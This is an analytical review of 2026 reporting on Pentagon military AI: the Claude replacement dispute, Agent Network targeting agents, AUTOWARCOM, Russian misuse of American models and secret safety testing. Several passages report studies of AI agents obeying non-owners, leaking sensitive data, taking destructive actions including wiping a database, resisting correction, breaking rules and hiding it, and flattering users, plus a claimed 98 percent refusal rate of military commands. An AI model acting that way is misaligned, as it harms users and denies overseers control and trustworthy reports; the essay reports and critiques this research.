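Tucker's sources thought the military would need at least three months to replace Claude with an equally powerful tool on its classified networks, and some said a year or more. Claude was one of two large generative models on those networks, and the only one of the two that was among the most advanced. A defense official said Claude was the easiest to install because it ran well on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest share of the Pentagon's cloud. Google's Gemini ran on Google's cloud, and the other AI companies had ties to Microsoft and Oracle.

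After installing a replacement for Claude, operators would have to rearrange the data they feed into it, work out again how to share data with intelligence agencies that also used Claude, and check that the new model did what they expected. The Pentagon didn't know how much work this would be, and was reportedly still asking its commands how much they used Claude.

Later reports supported the sources. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in March that it would take more than a month just to begin the switch. A contractor told Air Force Times (2026) that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran.

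The Pentagon had ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days of March 6, or by September 2. An official had told Tucker to expect more advanced models on GenAI.mil before summer, but ChatGPT and Grok arrived there only on August 31, Fortune reported. So "Grok is in" came almost eight months before Grok was available on that platform. Tucker's article on ChatGPT's arrival, listed in his Nextgov archive, describes it as approved for unclassified work. The harder problem of the classified networks remains. In May, Michael promised that the Pentagon would "never again" depend on a single AI supplier, according to Defense One.

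Two courts have since reached opposite results because the Pentagon had issued two designations under different laws. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued use in its systems a national-security risk (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*).

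Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to reconsider the ruling. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, since it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it.

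### Models built for the military

A military that wants to avoid a supplier's restrictions and dependence on its cloud could run smaller models itself. Tucker had already written about Pentagon interest in models that might run on a laptop. In *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war*, he reported on WarClaw, an AI agent from EdgeRunner AI, a company founded by veterans. WarClaw searches databases, interprets intelligence reports and drafts briefings. EdgeRunner trains its models in the cloud on selected military data, with help from former operators, but the models can run on the military's own computers without an internet connection.

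EdgeRunner's founder, Tyler Xuan Saltsman, argued for this approach by citing a paper he co-wrote. It reported that agents built on well-known models refuse military commands about 98 percent of the time. Tucker disclosed the co-authorship but did not examine the figure. It must depend heavily on which commands the researchers chose, because planners had used Claude for a raid on Venezuela and in the Iran war, which would have been nearly impossible if it refused almost everything.

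Tucker also cited researchers at Harvard, MIT and elsewhere who tested agents built on Claude and on Kimi, a Chinese model. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and carried out destructive actions. According to another paper, agents give an "illusion of control" because they can misinterpret an instruction or resist a correction without the operator noticing. Saltsman said that WarClaw, which is also an agent, needs its operator's permission before choosing a strategy and that people can audit its steps. Both safeguards would help if they work, but Tucker reported no independent test of either claim. Running a model locally does ensure that no supplier can switch it off during a mission.

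### The case for worse human judgement

In March 2026 Tucker published his fullest argument about the dangers of military AI, *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots; it's worse human judgement* (2026). He wrote that the debate over lethal autonomy, including the fight with Anthropic, "obscures a deeper danger", which is that officers who rely on commercial chatbots might become worse at telling fact from fiction. He found little evidence that the Pentagon was protecting them from this or even monitoring it.

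He supported the claim with three pieces of research. Morteza Dehghani of the University of Southern California and colleagues argued in a paper that language models make people write and reason alike. Dehghani told Tucker that this removes clues about who wrote a report and discourages experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions. The paper draws on other people's research and isn't an experiment, so it doesn't measure how much worse an analyst would become.

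At the Wharton School, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered short reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong, and could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, compared with people working alone, people with the chatbot scored about 25 percentage points higher when it was right and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave called this "cognitive surrender". Tucker wrote that people relied on the AI "even when they know it's wrong", but nobody told the participants which answers were wrong, and using the chatbot made them more confident.

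Those numbers are less discouraging than the headline. If they held generally, a chatbot would need to be right only about 38 percent of the time for its users to do better on average than people without one. Current models are far more accurate than that on such puzzles. But people accept most of the chatbot's mistakes, and when the output is a list of targets, one mistake can outweigh the benefit of many correct answers.

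The Princeton researchers Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths studied flattery by asking 557 people to discover a hidden rule behind sets of three numbers. An ordinary chatbot tended to offer examples that fit the rule a person already had in mind, which made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. People who saw examples drawn at random from the true rule discovered it about five times as often. An analyst who suspects that a building is a command post could become overconfident in the same way by asking a chatbot what supports that suspicion.

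Tucker connected this research to war by quoting an unnamed former senior military official who had helped deploy AI in combat. About two weeks into a conflict, the official said, commanders have worked through their prepared targets and demand more, so the question becomes "how fast can you generate targets?" At that point, officers want the most from a machine and have the least time to check its work. The official also suspected that safeguards were missing because of the rush to deploy the models.

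The chain is plausible, but the experiments cover only its beginning. The participants were civilians solving puzzles, with no training in intelligence, no colleagues checking their work and no lives at stake. The sessions were also too short to show that people lose an ability over time, which is what Tucker meant when he wrote that relying on AI can "erode" it.

Research closer to military decisions has found almost the reverse. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quoted a study that found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", with people especially reluctant to follow the software when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. In experiments for the Australian Army Research Centre, AI advice made no detectable difference, apparently because people trusted their own perception.

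These results weaken Tucker's argument where a person sees the situation directly and the software openly recommends a strike. They apply less to a staff officer who reads a chatbot's summary of a thousand reports, because that officer has nothing else to compare it with and may not think of the summary as advice. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* supports Tucker's argument, locating the main risk in how people use AI and sometimes rely on it too much. Keating (2026) also supports it in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, citing an "alarming incident" from the Iran war that CNN reported in September.

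Tucker's best evidence came from an Anthropic official, who told him that the company's chief worry was targeting lists, because it had never validated Claude for compiling them. The company also couldn't see how the military was using its tools, and learned only afterwards that planners had used them for the Venezuela raid. If an officer approves each name on a list that Claude compiled, no autonomous weapon is involved and neither of Anthropic's two exceptions applies, which leaves the officer's approval as the main safeguard.

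## Mid to late 2026: targeting agents, the autonomous warfare command and rival states

In June 2026, Tucker covered the launch of Agent Network, a system that offers commanders targets faster, in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. Agent Network is one of the seven lead projects in Hegseth's January strategy. Three months earlier, Tucker had warned that chatbots could make officers' judgement worse.

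### From intelligence feed to target option

Unlike a chatbot, which responds only when prompted, these agents run continuously. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, they scan the military's intelligence and operational systems, turn what they find into options and present these within seconds to a commander, who then decides what to do.

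Suppose a satellite image shows what looks like a missile launcher, a radio signal comes from the same spot, and a nearby drone unit is free for an hour. An analyst would have to notice each fact in a separate system, connect them and write a proposal. Agents could do all of that and show the commander an option to strike the launcher.

The Pentagon's AI office runs the project with the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Palantir contributes the technology behind Maven. Lumbra, a newer company led by military and intelligence veterans, contributes software for coordinating agents.

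The Pentagon says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the system would keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". By that description, Agent Network is not an autonomous weapon. But when agents reduce thousands of signals to five options, they limit what the commander can choose. If they misidentify a water truck as a launcher, the commander can catch the error only by checking the evidence behind the option.

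That takes time, which the system is meant to save. If ten officers each work a 12-hour shift and the agents send them 1,000 options, they have about seven minutes to check each one. With 5,000 options, they have less than a minute and a half. Faster agents weaken the human check unless the military adds officers or limits the number of options.

The military already had some experience working this way. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites reports that the military used Claude through Maven in the Iran war. The group considers the spread of modern AI into many more kinds of military work more urgent than autonomy itself. Tucker made a similar argument in March.

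### Sikka's argument about hard tasks

In his article on Agent Network, Tucker wrote that expectations for agents "may be running ahead of reality". He supported this with an argument by Vishal Sikka, whom he called a former chief executive of the software company SAP. (Sikka was SAP's chief technology officer, and later chief executive of Infosys.)

Sikka's argument starts from the fact that a language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and performs a limited number of operations for each. It uses the same procedure whether the question is easy or hard. Sikka then applies the Time Hierarchy Theorem, a basic result in computer science, which proves that computers can solve some problems only with more time. Some tasks must therefore need more operations than the model can perform. On those tasks, Tucker wrote, there is "no way" to stop the model from hallucinating, or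 giving a false answer as if it were true.

Suppose an agent has to compare every radar track in an area with every other track to find duplicates, and its model can make at most 100 comparisons per token. Thirty tracks make 435 pairs, so a model that had to answer in a single token could check fewer than a quarter of them, and its answer about the rest would be a guess.

But a model doesn't have to answer in one token. If it writes five tokens of reasoning first, it can make 500 comparisons, which is enough. Three thousand tracks make about 4.5 million pairs and would take 45,000 tokens, which is a lot, but current models can write that many. Tucker allows for this in his summary, where he wrote that a model fails when a task is more complex than "it has tokens to bring to that task."

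Long reasoning doesn't let the model solve every problem. Suppose the agent had to work out which of the thirty tracks belonged to the same enemy unit by examining every possible group. There are more than a billion groups, so at 100 groups per token, this would take over ten million tokens. The agent would do better to write a short program and have an ordinary computer run it. The program would be just as short for a billion groups as for a thousand, and the computer could finish quickly.

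The theorem still applies to the computer, and there are some problems neither could solve. But a room full of analysts couldn't solve them either, so the theorem gives no reason to trust people over agents. It also doesn't show that targeting tasks are among the impossible ones. And a model that runs out of steps could report that it hasn't finished instead of inventing an answer. Whether it does depends on how its developers trained it.

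Sikka's advice to take "extreme care" when using language models for work that requires accuracy is better than his argument for it. A model can give a commander the wrong target for reasons unrelated to the number of operations per token, such as because a photograph is a week old or because a school used to be a barracks.

### Fast agents and missing logbooks

For the opposing view, Tucker quoted Illia Pashkov, who founded SINT Labs and edits The Agent Times. Pashkov said that agents now write code, handle back-office work in finance and read intelligence, and that he had watched them "compress weeks of analyst work into an afternoon". Pashkov's business is agents, and his account of their speed doesn't show how often their work was right.

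Pashkov was also worried, but for a different reason than Sikka. He described a company whose agent had wiped a live production database, and said the danger was a confident agent "running without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". His warning is more useful than Sikka's because he named safeguards the Pentagon can build. A leash would limit which systems an agent can reach or change. A logbook would record what the agent read and did, so someone could trace how a bad target got onto the list. This is much the same as the "traceable" principle of 2019.

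An unnamed Pentagon official who works on intelligence security, but not on Agent Network, told Tucker that many offices were enthusiastically letting people build their own agents. The official admitted that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge. Tucker's article ends with an unqualified, unattributed sentence, "Governing all of them will be nearly impossible." It probably paraphrases the official.

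The doubt is plausible. If only one in a hundred of GenAI.mil's three million potential users built an agent, there would be 30,000 agents, far too many for the three people who were overseeing responsible AI in February. Agent Network should be easier to govern, because one office runs it and could require the same records from every agent. It would be harder to govern the agents that thousands of staff officers might build for themselves, some of which could produce summaries that are later used in Agent Network.

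That summer Tucker also reported on a study in which AI agents broke rules during an experiment and tried to hide it.

He also covered the opposite worry, that people in the military won't trust agents enough. A later article in his Defense One archive is headlined "Will airmen trust AI? The Air Force’s future plans depend on it". According to its subheading, making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Comfort alone is a poor goal, because people in the chatbot experiments accepted wrong answers. Training would be more useful if it taught airmen which outputs to doubt.

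### A command for autonomous warfare

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, or AUTOWARCOM, in a speech at Marine Corps Base Quantico in Virginia. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Combatant commands direct forces from all the services, either in a region such as the Pacific or in a specialty such as cyber operations.

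Hegseth had earlier spoken of a "sub-unified command", as Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* explains. That would have placed the autonomous warfare command under an existing combatant command. The new plan puts a four-star officer in charge and makes autonomous warfare equal to the other specialties.

The command is meant to advance autonomous and robotic capabilities across the services and should open in late 2027, according to Trevithick (2026), in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, writes that the main reason for creating it is an acquisition system that can't keep up with technological change. Giving a combatant command that problem is slightly odd, since the services normally buy the equipment and the commands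 use it. Special Operations Command is the best-known exception, with money and authority to buy its own. AUTOWARCOM would probably need something similar to speed up buying, since otherwise it could only ask the services to buy faster.

Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that each service would set up a component command.

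Congress can still delay or shrink the plan, because the Senate has to confirm the command's four-star leader and both chambers have to approve the money. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up funds are supposed to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The bill's passage was in doubt in late October.

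The sums have grown very quickly. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over from Replicator, had previously received about $226 million. The Pentagon requested nearly $74 billion for drones and defenses against them in fiscal 2027, according to a tally by Inside Government Contracts. That total is for the whole department rather than the command, but it shows how much spending a successful command might influence.

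Tucker responded a week after the announcement with the analysis piece *The Pentagon’s autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new* (2026). Its subheading is "AUTOWARCOM will have a big task. Luckily, it’s not starting from scratch." The headline and subheading offer advice to the command without questioning whether the military should have one.

The article's web address includes the words "patriot" and "maven". Patriot is the Army's air-defense missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. CNAS, a defense think tank in Washington, describes Patriot as highly automated and blames the shootdowns on a complex mix of human and machine failures (CNAS 2017). Soldiers were operating the system both times, so any command that relies on people to supervise fast, automated weapons has to explain why its operators would do better.

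### Revising the directive

The Pentagon also plans to revise Directive 3000.09, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the new version should cover software such as Agent Network. The think tank wants the directive to treat software that commands weapons and directs forces like a munition if the software can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It cites in support NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum that places accountability at every level of command and requires controllability, the ability to monitor an AI system's results and correct it.

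The proposal closes a gap, because a general could otherwise have software on a server make the decisions and call the drones that carry them out remotely controlled. But CSIS also wants to include any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is much broader. Agent Network would not meet the first test if a commander really makes every decision, but it would meet the second as soon as a commander accepted one of its targets. A program that schedules fuel deliveries for bombers would also meet the second test. A workable revision could cover agents that nominate targets and exclude those that only support an operation in other ways.

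Such a revision would matter a great deal to AUTOWARCOM. Hegseth wants the command to speed up buying, so he will have a reason to shorten the directive's reviews of new weapons just as the software makes those reviews harder.

### Russia's use of American models

In 2019, Tucker had reported on Chinese drones whose claimed autonomy was based on a manufacturer's advertising. *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones*, published in September 2026, instead covers Russia's use of American technology. The full headline also mentions "cyberattack bots, and fake news", and the subheading blames the Trump administration for not acting on the AI companies' warnings.

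Other reports suggest what such use involves. Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* describes a design in which AI would select a target and detonate the drone without a human in the loop. That would be an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. In November, Poda's *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (2026) cited an Anthropic report that Russian operators were handing entire espionage and weapons workflows to AI agents.

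This is better evidence than a sales brochure, because a company can examine what customers ask its model to do. But it is evidence only about programming, and a program written with Claude's help may fail on a drone in battle. If the program does work, closing the programmer's account won't stop the drone, because its software runs on board without Claude.

Anthropic told Tucker in March that it couldn't see how the American military was using its tools, yet it could report in some detail on what Russians were doing with them.

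The government could require AI companies to verify their customers or share warnings about suspicious accounts. This would make it harder for Russian programmers to use the best American models. But the programmers could switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately, and no company would see what they were doing.

### A "glaring omission"

Tucker's main complaint about the White House's technology policy also concerned open-weight models. In *What Trump’s tech strategy means for the military*, Tucker (2026) credited the administration with "key provisions to encourage innovation" but found a "glaring omission".

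The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) makes AI and autonomy one of three priorities for battlefield dominance, along with undersea warfare and space. It calls for mixing a few sophisticated platforms with many cheap ones, and for faster buying. An appendix names 14 critical technology areas. Under AI, it lists 12 subfields, including swarm intelligence, autonomous command and control, and interpretability, but not open-weight models.

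The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* sets out Tucker's argument that omitting open-weight AI is a serious oversight, because it favors a few well-connected companies and their energy-intensive approach over cheaper alternatives that researchers increasingly prefer. In January 2025 he had concluded that the race with China was coming to depend on "sheer computing power", but by August 2026 he was criticizing the White House strategy for backing the companies with the most computing power.

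Tucker relied on Michael Schiffer, a fellow at the Center for American Progress, who argues that export controls can no longer decide which country leads in AI. Schiffer wrote that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Developers had also built more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Such wide use gives China influence over standards and software, but the figures don't measure which country has the most capable models. The Next Web points out that Schiffer's essay never mentions the White House strategy, so Tucker made that connection himself.

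The omission may mean less than Tucker thought. The White House notes that the subfields "are not meant to be comprehensive" and promises more detailed plans for each technology. The list includes "foundation models," and open-weight models are foundation models whose developers have released the weights. The best argument for Tucker's view is that a plan could pay for better American models and still leave the rest of the world building on Chinese ones, because those were free to download.

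Open-weight models also matter to the military because units can run them on their own computers, as they can EdgeRunner's. The Next Web cites Jake Steckler, a researcher at GovAI, who wants more funding for AI that works without the cloud. Steckler found that the best object-detection models perform about 30 percent worse on small devices in the field than in the laboratory. Open weights wouldn't fix that drop, which comes from limited hardware and difficult conditions.

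Tucker wants Washington to act on the companies' warnings about Russia, but the open models he also wants it to promote would give Russian programmers tools that no company could monitor. Those programmers can already download Chinese models, so withholding American ones may achieve little unless the American models are better for their purposes. A sensible policy might therefore be to test whether models help with weapons and cyberattacks before releasing their weights, and to keep the most dangerous models closed.

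The White House also told agencies to make more use of waivers, including waivers for testing and evaluation, and said advisory boards should not impose requirements on programs. These changes could affect military safety more directly than the missing subfield. The limit on boards doesn't undo the Pentagon's ethics principles, which began as one such board's advice, but a future board might find it harder to get its advice adopted.

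### Safety tests behind closed doors

Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* (2026), published on August 5, is also about testing AI models before release. According to its subheading, lawmakers had criticized the administration's "ad-hoc" approach, while technology companies were proposing ideas "to keep federal contracts flowing".

Two days later a sister site ran the article as *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026). The new headline didn't mention models breaking free, and the new subheading was calmer, describing a process that "could influence how advanced AI is developed and used". Neither headline reliably reflects Tucker's own view.

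The White House planned to give details of its voluntary AI framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that a June order lets the government classify the tests that determine which models the framework covers. The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision. The public doesn't know the thresholds or which "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful models.

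Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed test of whether a model can break into a power grid could help someone trying to do so. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the thresholds, the list of participants and what happens when a model fails. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a company passed a demanding test or helped to write an easy one. Smaller and open-source laboratories also worry that rules made with a handful of large companies will favor those companies.

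By September 10, 2026, the White House had not released its framework for testing AI models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Defense Innovation Board was much more open about its ethics principles.
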